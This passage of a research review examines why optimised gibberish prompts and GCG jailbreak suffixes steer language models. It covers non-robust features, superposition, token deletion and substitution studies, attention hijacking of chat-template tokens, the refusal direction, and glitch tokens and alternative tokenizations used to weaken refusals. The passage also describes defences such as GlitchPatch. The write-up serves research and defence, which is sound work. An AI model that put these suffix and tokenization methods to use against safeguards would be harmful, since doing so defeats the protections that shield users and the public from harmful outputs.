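On the two smaller models, unnatural instructions beat no instructions by only 3.1 and 2.3 points, and natural instructions beat them by only 4.1 and 2.3. A model can evidently learn most of what this test measures from the answers alone. On the multiple-choice questions, Llama 3 8B did best with no instructions, scoring 57.9% against 54.5% with natural ones. At this size, a near tie between natural and unnatural training is therefore weak evidence that unnatural instructions carry useful signals, since almost any instructions would come close.

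The results for Llama 3 70B are better evidence. Natural instructions raised its score by 12.9 points over no instructions, and unnatural ones raised it by 11.7. Random tokens added nothing, so the model learned from the content of the unnatural strings and not merely from having text before each answer.

But the surviving words in Duan and colleagues' data point to the right answer, so a model could produce the same result by learning to follow instructions from those words alone. The image experiment by Ilyas and colleagues avoided this problem because its visible objects pointed to the wrong label, so a classifier could succeed only by using something else.

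A second training test used garbled school maths problems. Models trained on them solved 31.8% of new garbled problems on average, compared with 20.6% after training on the natural versions, 14.5% with no questions and 11.9% with random tokens. The garbled problems must share something that models can learn and apply to new examples. Models could be learning a common set of cues, or just learning to ignore stray code and look for the numbers.

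Duan and colleagues say that training on the garbled maths questions did not match training on the natural ones, although the image result suggests that learning should also transfer from garbled problems to ordinary ones. They suspect the questions were too long for the search to garble without losing information.

### Suffixes that set a style

The strings that weaken safety training are usually added to the end of a plain request rather than paraphrasing it. In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether these suffixes might represent features of ordinary writing, such as layout or tone.

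In one study, researchers had a model rewrite the answers to 1,000 harmless questions in one style, either as verse or as a structured list of points. They then searched for a single suffix that would produce that style when added to any question. The suffixes made of real tokens did so for 74–89% of new harmless questions on two chat models, Mistral-7B and Llama 2. The list-style suffix also made both models comply with many harmful requests, though the search had used no harmful examples. The verse suffix weakened refusals in Mistral-7B but had no measurable effect on them in Llama 2.

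A suffix can therefore push a model towards an ordinary style and weaken a safeguard at the same time. This result is weaker evidence about suffixes found by a normal attack, because the researchers chose the style in advance and optimised for it. In a reverse experiment, they searched for suffixes that worked on harmful requests and then added them to harmless questions. Some changed the style of the answers. One made answers look like BASIC programs and another made them repetitive, each in somewhat more than half of cases.

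Other suffixes produced no recognisable style. Zhao and colleagues note that these suffixes may contain either no feature or one that people can't identify. Their method detects only styles that a human reader notices, so it can't find the kind of hidden pattern that Ilyas and colleagues described. The two groups also use "feature" differently. For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature must help to predict labels on ordinary data, whereas a suffix can reliably produce verse even if its tokens don't appear near verse in real text.

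### Interference between stored features

Signals may also come from how a network stores information. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. In this literature, a feature is a property that the network encodes, such as "is written in French". A dimension is one number in the list that describes the network's internal state.

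On a common view, each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. Two dimensions have room for two directions at right angles, which don't affect each other. A third direction has to overlap with at least one of them. When the network reads the strength of feature j, it gets

reading of j = strength of j + sum over other features i of (strength of i × overlap between i and j)

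The sum is called interference. It stays small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once. Suppose 50 unrelated features each overlap with "French" by 0.05, and another 50 by −0.05. If all 100 are active at strength 1, their effects cancel. But if an input sets the first 50 to 1 and the other 50 to −1, they add 100 × 0.05 = 5 to the reading, and the network may respond as it would to a lot of French.

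Because the features are unrelated, ordinary writing would seldom produce such a combination, but a search free to mix unrelated tokens might. Superposition could explain why a string works without any recognisable cue, and why fluent text works less well.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the connection between superposition and vulnerability to attack in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then try to reconstruct them. These networks store more features in the same space when fewer are active at once, so the researchers varied how many were active to change the amount of superposition. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition. Training the networks on attacks reduced both their vulnerability and the number of features per dimension.

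In ResNet18, a real image network, Gorton and Lewis could test whether networks trained to resist attacks have less superposition, but not whether reducing superposition makes a network harder to attack. They compared a standard version with resistant versions trained by other researchers. They had no direct measure of superposition, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rebuild a network's internal state from a small number of active features. It rebuilt the states of the resistant networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. But those states might be easier to rebuild for other reasons, for instance if resistant networks discard fine detail. The title of their paper therefore claims more than this experiment on a real network supports.

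*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) predicts which attack should work best if interference between features causes the vulnerability. In a small artificial task, a network had to pick the class with the most evidence after passing its input through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. A standard search found attacks that pointed close to the predicted direction, with a similarity of 0.92–0.97 on a scale where random directions score 0. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

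The artificial networks also suggest why attacks transfer. When features in the training data occurred independently, networks arranged them differently from one training run to the next, and 5% of attacks transferred. The rate was 98% when strong correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement each time.

The pattern was weaker in image transformers. On CIFAR-10, with only two dimensions before the final layer, the overlaps between classes predicted the effects of attacks on other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions for the ten classes, the correlation fell to 0.16, but attacks still succeeded. Having as many dimensions as classes therefore doesn't make a real image network safe. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

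Superposition would certainly be useful in language models. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B uses 4,096 numbers to represent its state at each position but chooses among more than 128,000 tokens, or about 31 per dimension. But there is little direct evidence that interference makes text attacks work.

In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find pairs of features in Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small that overlap inside the model but have unrelated meanings. Pushing the model's internal state along one feature's direction made words linked to the other feature more likely, and the effect grew with the overlap. Patterns shared by the two small models also affected larger Llama and Gemma models, and in some tests placing text snippets before the input was enough to produce an effect.

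Other results from the same work are harder to reconcile with interference. When Gong and colleagues pushed the state along directions derived from tokens, the effects were about ten times larger but barely depended on the overlap. If overlap were the main cause, pushing with the target feature's own tokens should work best, but it worked less well than pushing with those of unrelated features. Their experiments also changed general tendencies in the next word, which is much less than making a model write a chosen sentence.

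### What follows for data and scale

If working strings use non-robust features, more ordinary training data won't remove the weakness. A feature's usefulness is an average over the data a model might be given, and a larger sample only makes the estimate of that average more accurate. A word that really occurs twice as often in positive reviews will still do so in a set a thousand times larger. More data would remove accidental cues, such as a rare name that happened to appear in three positive reviews and no negative ones, so the gap might shrink at first and then level off.

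Adversarial training should help more, because it changes what the model gains from a fragile cue. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the data as they are, while adversarial training minimises the loss after the worst permitted change:

ordinary: average of loss(x)

adversarial: average of the highest loss(x + δ)

A cue that an attacker can reverse is useless under the second objective, even if it helps on every normal input. A model that stops using the cue may lose some accuracy. For text, the benefit also depends on which changes to the input the developers include.

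Models that are better at interpreting text may respond more strongly to unnatural strings, because they can recognise a Hungarian word or a misspelled name that a weaker model treats as noise. The largest open model Duan and colleagues tested answered more questions from garbled contexts than the two smaller ones. Among the image networks, too, the designs that learned more from altered photos were easier to fool. But the same ability could also protect a model. If it recovers a harmful request from a garbled prompt, it has a chance to refuse, and a model that understands a plain request well may be less affected by the nonsense after it.

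Under superposition, the prediction instead depends on the number of dimensions per feature. A wider network that stored the same features would need less overlap and should be harder to steer. Doubling the width of Llama 3 8B to 8,192 dimensions, with the same vocabulary, would reduce the ratio from about 31 tokens per dimension to 16. But larger models trained on more data probably also learn more features. If the number of features grows as fast as the width, the overlap stays about the same, and if it grows faster, larger models could be easier to steer.

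The width required also depends on how many features are active at once. Shi and colleagues report that, in theoretical models, a simple linear readout that works for every combination of active features needs a width that grows almost with the square of their number. Gorton and Lewis found that strong attacks activated 2.8 times as many features as normal images in the last stage of ResNet18. If the theoretical rule applied there, reading all of these features reliably would take almost 2.8² (about eight) times the width that normal images need. Ordinary training puts little pressure on a network to reserve that much width for inputs that don't appear in training.

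An experiment could distinguish the two accounts by training language models of different widths on the same text and attacking them with equally strong searches. Non-robust features belong to the data, so they should remain as width grows. Interference should fall, unless the wider models use the extra dimensions to store more features. The researchers would therefore have to estimate how many features each model stores, which current methods can do only indirectly.

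## What does a model do internally with a working sequence?

If a string works through cues the model learned from ordinary text, the model should process those cues much as it does in a sentence, and many of the other tokens should hardly matter. If it works because training didn't shape the model's behaviour on gibberish, the model may process it in a way that it doesn't process ordinary text. Researchers have tested these explanations by deleting, replacing and shuffling tokens, and by measuring the model's internal state.

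### What single tokens do

Rakotonirina and colleagues studied 208 ten-token prompts, each of which made Pythia-6.9B write a specific sentence ending word for word. For each prompt, they also had the natural passage that first led the model to write that ending. They excluded endings that closely matched the source text, since the model might have memorised them.

They first deleted tokens for as long as the output stayed the same. This shortened 73% of the prompts, by 2.6 tokens on average, so about a fifth of all the tokens were not needed to produce the output. The search must fill ten slots even when seven tokens would be enough. Numbers, punctuation, code fragments and other non-words made up 47% of the deleted tokens but only 24% of those that remained, so part of what makes these prompts look strange has no effect on the output.

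The researchers could hardly ever delete or replace the last token of a prompt without ruining the output. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the prompts never occur in Pythia's training corpus, but the pair that joins the prompt to the output is typically about as common as a pair in normal text. The search apparently depends on a natural join there much more than anywhere else.

The prompt for "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing" consists of "pulls", "proper", "Ryan", "SP", "184", "critics", "Mat", a character that is hard to print, "embry" and an opening quotation mark. The model still writes this sentence when "proper", "SP", "184", "Mat" and the hard-to-print character are removed from the prompt. This leaves "pulls", "Ryan", "critics", "embry" and the opening quotation mark. The natural passage also contains a name and the start of a quotation.

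Next, Rakotonirina and colleagues tried the 10,000 most common tokens of the corpus in each position of the shortened prompts. For 76% of the prompt tokens, at least one substitute left the output unchanged. The average number of such substitutes was 303 but the median was 15, so some tokens had hundreds and others almost none. The researchers call tokens with many substitutes fillers and those with few keywords. A keyword's substitutes tend to be related to it, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran".

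Another prompt, "crossesFootnote Several panels accidentally have feather 517 chant collectively", makes the model continue with ", as if they were a single bird." Replacing "Several" with the unrelated word "Accordingly" doesn't change the continuation, as expected if "Several" is filler. Replacing "feather" with "bands" makes the continuation mention a band instead of a bird. The last token, "collectively", naturally precedes a phrase about many things acting as one.

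Few replacements work as neatly as this one. When a replacement changed exactly one word of the output, the substitute token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one 59% of the time, compared with 48% for the original token. Meaning tends to carry over from prompt to output, but only modestly.

Most tokens are also less replaceable than the word "filler" implies. The median token has 15 working substitutes out of 10,000 (0.15%), and the average is 303 (3%). The test is strict, since a substitute fails if it changes a single word of the output. Even so, the text around the keywords in these prompts is not arbitrary.

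Rakotonirina and colleagues ran the same tests on the natural passages and got similar results. Almost all of the passages could lose tokens, 24 out of 39 on average, which left about 15, compared with about 8 in the machine-made prompts. The last token again mattered most. A search that ignores grammar can therefore find a prompt that produces the same output with roughly half as many tokens, which fits the idea that each of its tokens provides more evidence. But the comparison is biased towards the machine-made prompts, because the sample includes only successful searches and nobody had optimised the natural passages for their endings.

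Idle tokens were less common in the only chat-trained model of the six the researchers tested. They could shorten 60% of the prompts for OLMo-7B but only 27% for its chat version, where they deleted an average of 0.4 tokens per prompt. Chat training may make exact control harder, so that the search needs all ten slots.

The four researchers also marked the tokens that seemed important. Those tokens had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 35 for the tokens marked unimportant. The researchers had seen the output before they judged, so the result shows that people can recognise the useful tokens afterwards, but they might not be able to predict the output from the prompt.

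### A separate route for gibberish?

An earlier study by three of the same researchers suggests the opposite. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) asked two small models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, to recall facts, such as the continent a place belongs to. One hand-written prompt followed the place name with "belongs to the continent of". AutoPrompt's version was "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough". Across all the facts, the larger model answered 46% correctly with AutoPrompt's prompts and 29% with the hand-written ones.

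Kervadec and colleagues then recorded which units were active inside the models. A unit is a single number in one of the layers that process each position separately, and earlier work suggests that such units store associations. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in active units was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same kind and 13 to 26 between prompts of different kinds. These ranges include a third kind of prompt, made of freely chosen vectors instead of tokens. A simple classifier could identify a prompt's kind from the activity in any layer. They suggest that the models have by chance developed a distinct pathway for unnatural language.

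To find out what the units respond to, the researchers looked for the vocabulary entries that activate each unit most. Units typical of hand-written prompts responded mostly to well-formed words. In the smaller model, units typical of AutoPrompt prompts often responded to programming terms, numbers and stray symbols. In the larger model, they responded to more ordinary words, and the overlap between kinds of prompt also tended to be higher. This description of the AutoPrompt units is based on only four units in each model.

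Low overlap in active units is weak evidence for a separate pathway, because different tokens activate different units regardless of how the model uses them. A prompt with an equals sign and broken words may well activate units for code, even if the answer depends only on "Antarctica". A useful control would add irrelevant code fragments to a hand-written prompt and measure the overlap again. If the overlap fell just as far, there would be no need for a separate pathway to explain the result for gibberish prompts.

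The attention measurements are slightly more consistent with the idea that only a few tokens are useful. In the smaller model, 90% of the attention fell on 30% of the tokens in AutoPrompt's prompts and on 34% in hand-written ones. In the larger model the figures were nearly the same, at 29% and 31%.

Kervadec and colleagues also ran the search on three copies of OPT-1.3b with random weights, and the prompts it found scored 0% in nearly all cases. Gibberish prompts must therefore work because of something the model learned in training, not the network's design alone.

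*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* includes a more direct test. Melamed and colleagues paired natural prompts with gibberish that had a similar effect, using 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters. Like Kervadec and colleagues, they could distinguish the two by the model's internal state, even when their classifiers used only a small part of it. They then set the numbers in that state that best distinguished the prompts to zero and measured how much the model's ten most likely next tokens changed.

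In most layers of most models, zeroing the numbers that separate gibberish from natural text changed the predictions about equally for both kinds of prompt, and by more than zeroing randomly chosen numbers did. If the models processed gibberish separately, the predictions should have changed much more for gibberish prompts. The models apparently use these numbers for both kinds. This test is stronger evidence than a measure of overlap, because the researchers changed the model's state and observed the effect on its predictions.

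They also estimated each prompt's prediction at every layer. In chat-trained models, the predictions for paired prompts started out similar, diverged in the middle layers and converged in the last few. The convergence is not very informative, since the researchers had kept only pairs with similar outputs. The similarity at the start may also be misleading, because they measured it at the last token, which is often a punctuation mark in both prompts. The divergence in the middle layers is more informative and agrees with the low overlap in Kervadec and colleagues' data.

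In one of their controls, the classifiers did little better than chance at separating natural prompts from randomly generated ones. This is puzzling because random strings formed their own cluster in Cherepanova and Zou's plots. If the control is right, the internal signature is specific to strings that a search has optimised, rather than a feature of unfamiliar text in general.

Deleting single tokens gave similar results for fluent and gibberish prompts. In a small model trained on children's stories, removing the full stop from "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." changed the model's behaviour by 14.8, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The next most important token, "Tom", scored 7.7. In the gibberish counterpart, the full stop scored 16.2 and the next token, "Bee", scored only 2.8.

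Both sides can be right about what they measured. Gibberish does produce unusual activity inside a model, but tests that intervene on the model's internals suggest that much of the processing is the same as for a sentence. All of this evidence comes from models of at most 12 billion parameters, and mostly from harmless tasks.

### Suffixes that suppress refusals

When a base model continues a prompt, the search can choose the last token, which matters most. With a chat model, software adds a few fixed template tokens after the user's message to mark where the reply begins, so the search can't choose the last token and the suffix has to influence the reply through the template tokens.

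Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied GCG attacks mainly on the small chat model Gemma 2 2B. They took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked only the attention from the suffix to the template tokens. Nearly all the attacks then failed, while blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text stopped them only occasionally. Blocking attention to the template tokens also stopped most attacks when the researchers had already written an agreeable opening for the reply, so the suffix does more than produce that opening.

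They also ran the test in reverse on 300 pairs, each with a failed and a successful attack on the same request. When they copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one, most of the failed attacks succeeded.

To measure the suffix's influence, they split an attention layer's output at the last template token into the contributions of individual tokens. If Y is the total and C is the part that comes from the suffix, then

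dominance of the suffix = (C · Y) / (Y · Y)

where the dot multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. The scores of all the tokens add up to 1. Suppose Y is (2, 0), the suffix contributes (1.8, 0.5) and the request contributes (0.2, −0.5). The suffix then has a dominance of 3.6/4 = 0.9, and the request has 0.1.

GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of any other kind of suffix the researchers tried, including random text, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions and forceful plain-English demands that the model cooperate. With GCG suffixes, the contribution of the harmful request nearly vanished in many layers.

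More dominant suffixes also tended to work on a larger share of requests. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between a suffix's dominance in one of the later layers and the share of requests it worked on was 0.55, which accounts for about 30% of the variation in rank. The pattern was similar when the researchers looked only at cases where the model had refused, so high dominance is not just a side effect of the model agreeing.

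Ben-Tov and colleagues then weakened the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's text to the template tokens. In tests on three models, attack success fell from 60% to 9%, 16% and 24%, while scores on ordinary tasks dropped by at most about two percentage points. But the measure covers only the size of the suffix's influence in the direction of the layer's total output, not what that influence represents in the model.

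### The refusal direction

Part of the meaning comes from a pattern that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* defined it as a difference between two averages:

refusal direction = average internal state after harmful requests − average internal state after harmless requests

Subtracting this direction from the internal state makes a model refuse harmful requests less often, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used it to ask why a suffix found for one request often works on another. They ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, for each of four chat models, and tried every suffix on the other requests. They then compared success with three quantities:

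- Refusal connectivity is how far the internal state lies along the refusal direction when the request has no suffix.
- Suffix push is how far the suffix moves the state back along that direction.
- Orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the state at right angles to it.

In a two-dimensional example, the refusal direction is (1, 0). The request alone gives the state (5, 1), and adding the suffix changes it to (2, 5). The refusal connectivity is then 5, the push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 4.

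The next table shows Ball and colleagues' results as changes in the odds of success. Each entry is the factor by which the odds are multiplied when one quantity rises by one standard deviation and the other two are at their averages.

| Quantity | Qwen2.5 3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.84 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 21 | 32 | 37 | 2.9 |
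| Orthogonal shift | 1.3 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 1.7 |

A stronger push was associated with more success on all four models. The orthogonal shift raised the odds of success on two models and lowered them on the other two. When Ball and colleagues analysed the shift alone, it was associated with more success on all four, probably because suffixes that push hard also move the state in other directions. Similarity in meaning between the two requests predicted transfer only weakly.

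The results were less consistent between models. The push again predicted the success of suffixes from Llama 3.2 on Qwen. So few suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama 3.2 that no quantity had a significant effect.

*From Stories to Features* (2026) studied a wider set of concepts, each with its own direction in the internal state. Across several models, optimised suffixes moved the state towards concepts such as harmful content and disclosing secrets before the model had written anything. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards fulfilling a request written in cipher. The model may therefore represent the gibberish partly as encoded text, which would be a response learned from its training data. This interpretation depends on how well the researchers' labels describe the directions, and the cipher result comes from one model.

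### Does fluent text move the same quantities?

Ball and colleagues had Vicuna reword each harmful request ten times and measured how the rewording changed the request's position along the refusal direction. Requests further along it were harder to attack, but the correlation was only −0.18 on Llama 3.2 and −0.08 on Qwen, which corresponds to about 3% and 0.6% of the variation in success. The attacks still used gibberish suffixes, so the experiment doesn't measure how well a fluent suffix would work.

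Ball and colleagues also cite earlier work in which various attacks made harmful requests look more like harmless ones inside the model, though in different ways. In Ben-Tov and colleagues' comparison, demands in plain English, a known way past safety training, had lower dominance than GCG suffixes. Gibberish may have a more extreme effect on the same quantities, or fluent attacks may depend more on other mechanisms. Researchers could test these explanations by comparing the push and dominance of gibberish and fluent suffixes matched for success rate.

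### Token order

In experiments by Rakotonirina and colleagues, the effect of a working string depended on the order of its tokens, so the string was not just a collection of cues. They had expected every token except the last to work in any order. After they shuffled all the tokens, the overlap between the new output and the original was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping the last token in place raised it only to 0.06. The corresponding figures for the shortened natural passages were 0.02 and 0.03.

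Some of this damage comes from separating the pieces of a word. The prompts also slightly favour natural token order. Where the corpus contained a pair of neighbouring tokens in either order, the prompt had the more common order 60.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if order were random.

Other studies disagree about whether gibberish depends on order more than ordinary language does. *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts* (2023) tested prompts for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Shuffling lowered the accuracy of AutoPrompt's prompts by about 14% and that of hand-written prompts by less. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed and colleagues found that tolerance to shuffling depended on the model family. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, October 2026) reported that shuffling effective suffixes cut the share of decisions they flipped from 46% to zero, but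 the suffixes were mostly real English words and the model only chooses between fixed answers.

The scoring rules explain some of the disagreement. A test that requires an exact sentence or a flipped decision may record no effect when shuffling leaves half of it intact, whereas Melamed and colleagues measured gradual changes in the model's behaviour. The kind of string also matters. Rakotonirina and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the prompts that transfer best between models contain more English words and depend less on order. Those prompts may rely on word meanings, which models share, while others may rely on arrangements that suit only one model.

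### Correlation and cause

The push correlates strongly with success but may not cause it. Ball and colleagues measured the push at the end of the user's message, after the model had processed the suffix and just before it began to reply. The refusal direction is defined as what separates harmful requests from harmless ones, so any suffix that made the model treat a harmful request as harmless would produce a large push, however it did so. The push may therefore indicate that the model is about to comply but not explain how the suffix caused it to.

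Experiments that add or subtract the refusal direction show that it influences refusals. A stronger test of the suffixes would restore the part of the model's state that a successful suffix removed and check whether the model refuses again. Ben-Tov and colleagues' blocking and copying tests come closer to this and establish that the suffix works largely through the template tokens. They don't explain why those tokens gain so much influence. The search might have found a cue about how to reply that models learned from text, or an accidental feature of the weights that safety training never corrected.

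For harmless outputs, the evidence favours the view that the model processes the useful tokens in a working sequence in the ordinary way, and that some other tokens do nothing, over the view that it has a separate system for gibberish. The evidence is less clear for refusals, because GCG suffixes have more influence than any of the fluent text they were compared with.

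## How much comes from the way text is split into tokens?

Some of the weakness may arise when the tokenizer splits text into tokens, before the model processes the prompt. The vocabulary may contain tokens that rarely appeared in the training data. It also allows many ways to split a familiar word, but the training text uses only one. A search that picks tokens freely can exploit both the rare tokens and the unused splits.

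### How tokens enter the vocabulary

Most current language models use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary from a sample of text. It starts with single characters or bytes, then repeatedly joins the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in the sample and adds the result as a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

Suppose the sample contains "quiz" six times, "cat" five times and "hat" four times. The letters "a" and "t" occur together nine times, more than any other pair, so "at" is the first new token. Each pair inside "quiz" occurs six times, while "c" and "at" now occur together five times. If ties go to the leftmost pair, the next three merges create "qu", "qui" and "quiz", and the fifth creates "cat".

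The tokenizer splits new text by applying these merges in the same order. It therefore always turns "cat" into one token, even though the vocabulary also allows "c" followed by "at", or three single letters. The single token is the word's canonical tokenization.

The tokenizer never produces "qu" or "qui" on this sample either, because they occur only inside "quiz". They stay in the vocabulary, but a model trained on the same text would never receive them as input. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found similar leftover tokens in real vocabularies. GPT-2's includes "TheNitrome", a fragment of the longer token "TheNitromeFan".

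Developers create more under-trained tokens when they build the tokenizer from one corpus and train the model on another. A string that is common in the first corpus but absent from the second gets a token that the model never learns to handle. A single file can be enough to create such a token, because byte-pair encoding counts how often a string occurs, not how many documents contain it. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens in the code model StarCoder2 to one document, which repeats placeholder Latin to illustrate the length of variable names in Java.

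More tokens can end up under-trained when a model and its tokenizer are trained on different data. GPT-NeoX-20B and its tokenizer were trained on the same data, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 of its roughly 50,000 tokens as under-trained. OLMo v1.7 uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different data, and it had 178.

### SolidGoldMagikarp

*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) made these tokens widely known. Rumbelow and Watkins had been clustering the token embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J. Their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), explains that the same few strange tokens kept turning up closest to the centres of different clusters. These tokens, one of which was " SolidGoldMagikarp" (with a leading space), also lay near the centre of the whole set of 50,257.

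Prompts containing these tokens made GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave oddly, and some replies insulted Watkins. Many of the tokens also made GPT-3's answers vary at a setting where the same prompt should always produce the same answer. By mid-February 2023, OpenAI appeared to have fixed the problem in ChatGPT, though not in some of its other models.

A reader commenting on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* traced several of the strings to the user names of the most active members of r/counting, a Reddit forum where people count upwards together. Willison (2023) reports that one member, davidjl123, had posted there 163,477 times, and that GPT-4 read the token " davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". Names repeated so often could get their own tokens, but they would rarely appear in a model's training data if that data left out the forum.

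In *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, GPT-J lost more accuracy on these strings than GPT-2 XL did, although GPT-J is about four times as large. This is consistent with Land and Bartolo's finding of 200 under-trained tokens in GPT-J and 67 in GPT-2 XL. They think GPT-J has more because its training data differ more from the data used to build the tokenizer.

### Detecting under-trained tokens

Training changes a token's input embedding mainly when the token appears in the text. Many developers also apply weight decay, which steadily shrinks a model's weights, so the embedding of an absent token drifts towards zero. An embedding close to zero therefore suggests that the token appeared rarely or never in training.

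This sign fails when a model uses one table of embeddings for both input and output, because every training step then also teaches the model not to produce the unused tokens. Their embeddings end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of tokens known to be unused, call the result u, and compare it with each token's embedding e:

distance = 1 − (e · u) / (length of e × length of u)

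A distance near zero suggests that the model has hardly learned the token. Land and Bartolo then test the most suspicious 2% of tokens with repetitive prompts that would make the model very likely to produce a normal token. They confirm a token as under-trained if its probability stays below 1% on all of these prompts. When they ran this check on OLMo's whole vocabulary, 191 tokens met the criterion, including 175 from the most suspicious 2%. In most models, the confirmed tokens made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

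Other detectors look for "glitch tokens", a broader term for tokens that a model mishandles. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, found 7,895 of them by testing seven models. Their tool, GlitchHunter, relies on such tokens clustering in the embedding space. It needs 73% fewer queries than testing every token, but finds only 63% of the glitch tokens on average. The newer GlitchMiner uses a gradient-guided search, much as GCG does.

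### How common they are, and whether splitting them helps

In *GlitchPatch* (October 2026), Tang, Qi and colleagues tested every vocabulary entry of ten open models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4. Each model had to repeat the entry, spell it and count its characters. The models failed at least one task on between 11.9% and 19.5% of entries.

Many of these entries are not under-trained, since a model can know a word well and still miscount its letters. The share falls to between 6.8% and 9.6% if only repetition failures are counted. That is still far above Land and Bartolo's figures. They confirmed 556 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 8B, while Tang and colleagues found 11,733 repetition failures in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. The tests differ in strictness, since Tang and colleagues counted a single inexact answer as a failure.

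In one of their examples, a model asked about "fort awesome", with a space, describes an icon library. Without the space, the tokenizer produces a single glitch token, "fortawesome", and the model describes a game about building forts.

Deleting the merge that creates a glitch token can repair the problem, but it may also damage normal tokens that depend on that merge. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer also uses it to build the normal token "Infrastructure". Deleting every merge that creates a glitch token at once repaired 41% of this model's glitch tokens but damaged 6.5% of its normal ones, so the total number of failures rose.

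GlitchPatch instead leaves the tokenizer unchanged and replaces each glitch token, after tokenization, with normal tokens that spell the same text. It tests up to eight candidate splits on the model and keeps the best. This repaired 85.1% of glitch tokens on average and did not change the normal ones. Splitting glitch tokens into single characters repaired only about half of them on the three models where Tang and colleagues tried it, so the choice of split matters a lot.

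Because the text and the model's weights stay the same, this is good evidence that the original split caused the failures. The 85% probably overstates the practical benefit, since GlitchPatch picks its splits using tests much like the final ones, though worded differently. On more realistic tasks, such as answering questions about a named thing or completing a name in code, average accuracy rose from 45% to 68%.

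### Erratic output and chosen output

Li and colleagues found that anomalous tokens most often produced misspellings and random characters. When they asked an older OpenAI model about "TheNitrome", it talked about curry dishes. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* reports that GPT-3 models trained to follow instructions reacted to these tokens much as their base models did, consistently enough to identify the base model. Pretraining had largely fixed the reactions, so a searcher can trigger one but has little control over what it will be.

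Under-trained tokens may still help an attack that aims only to avoid a refusal. Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model, and the models gave unsafe replies to 23.4% of them. After GlitchPatch split the tokens differently, the rate fell to 6.1%. The characters in the requests stayed the same, so most of the unsafe replies depended on the glitch tokens themselves.

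Optimised strings can contain under-trained tokens. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* counted the tokens in its attack strings against Llama 2 and found that a few appeared repeatedly, including "Mediabestanden" and "oreferrer", which Land and Bartolo list as under-trained in that model. Brackets, punctuation and a piece of the marker that separates the speakers' turns were also frequent.

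To show that searches favour under-trained tokens, researchers would have to compare how often these tokens appear in the sequences found with how often they would appear by chance. Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 under-trained tokens in the 32,000-token vocabulary of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. If a search picked tokens at random, it would average one of these per 80 strings of 20 tokens (20 × 20/32,000 = 0.0125 per string). No study seems to have made this comparison, so nobody knows whether effective sequences use under-trained tokens more often than chance, or by how much.

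Other results suggest that searches can succeed without under-trained tokens. Melamed and colleagues' search did about as well when limited to tokens from English text, which should have excluded most of them. In *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, strings made only of non-alphabetic tokens, which rules out tokens like "Mediabestanden", were at least as good as ordinary attack strings at making a model reveal its hidden instructions, though they usually failed on another task.

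A token can also look strange without being under-trained. About a quarter of the tokens that mattered in Rakotonirina and colleagues' prompts were numbers, punctuation, code fragments or other non-words, but many of these are common on web pages and in programs.

### The same string with different tokens

So far, unnatural tokens have come with unnatural text. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) separates the two by changing how a request is split into tokens without changing its characters, so a person reading it would see no difference.

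Llama 3's tokenizer splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", but "peng" and "uin" are also in its vocabulary. The word has six gaps between letters, and each gap either is or isn't a boundary, so there are at most 2⁶ = 64 ways to split it. A split is possible only if all its pieces are in the vocabulary. The number of splits grows exponentially with the length of the text.

Geh and colleagues measure a split's distance from the canonical one by counting the token insertions needed to turn one into the other, ignoring deletions. Turning "p" and "enguin" into "peng" and "uin" takes two insertions, so the distance is 2.

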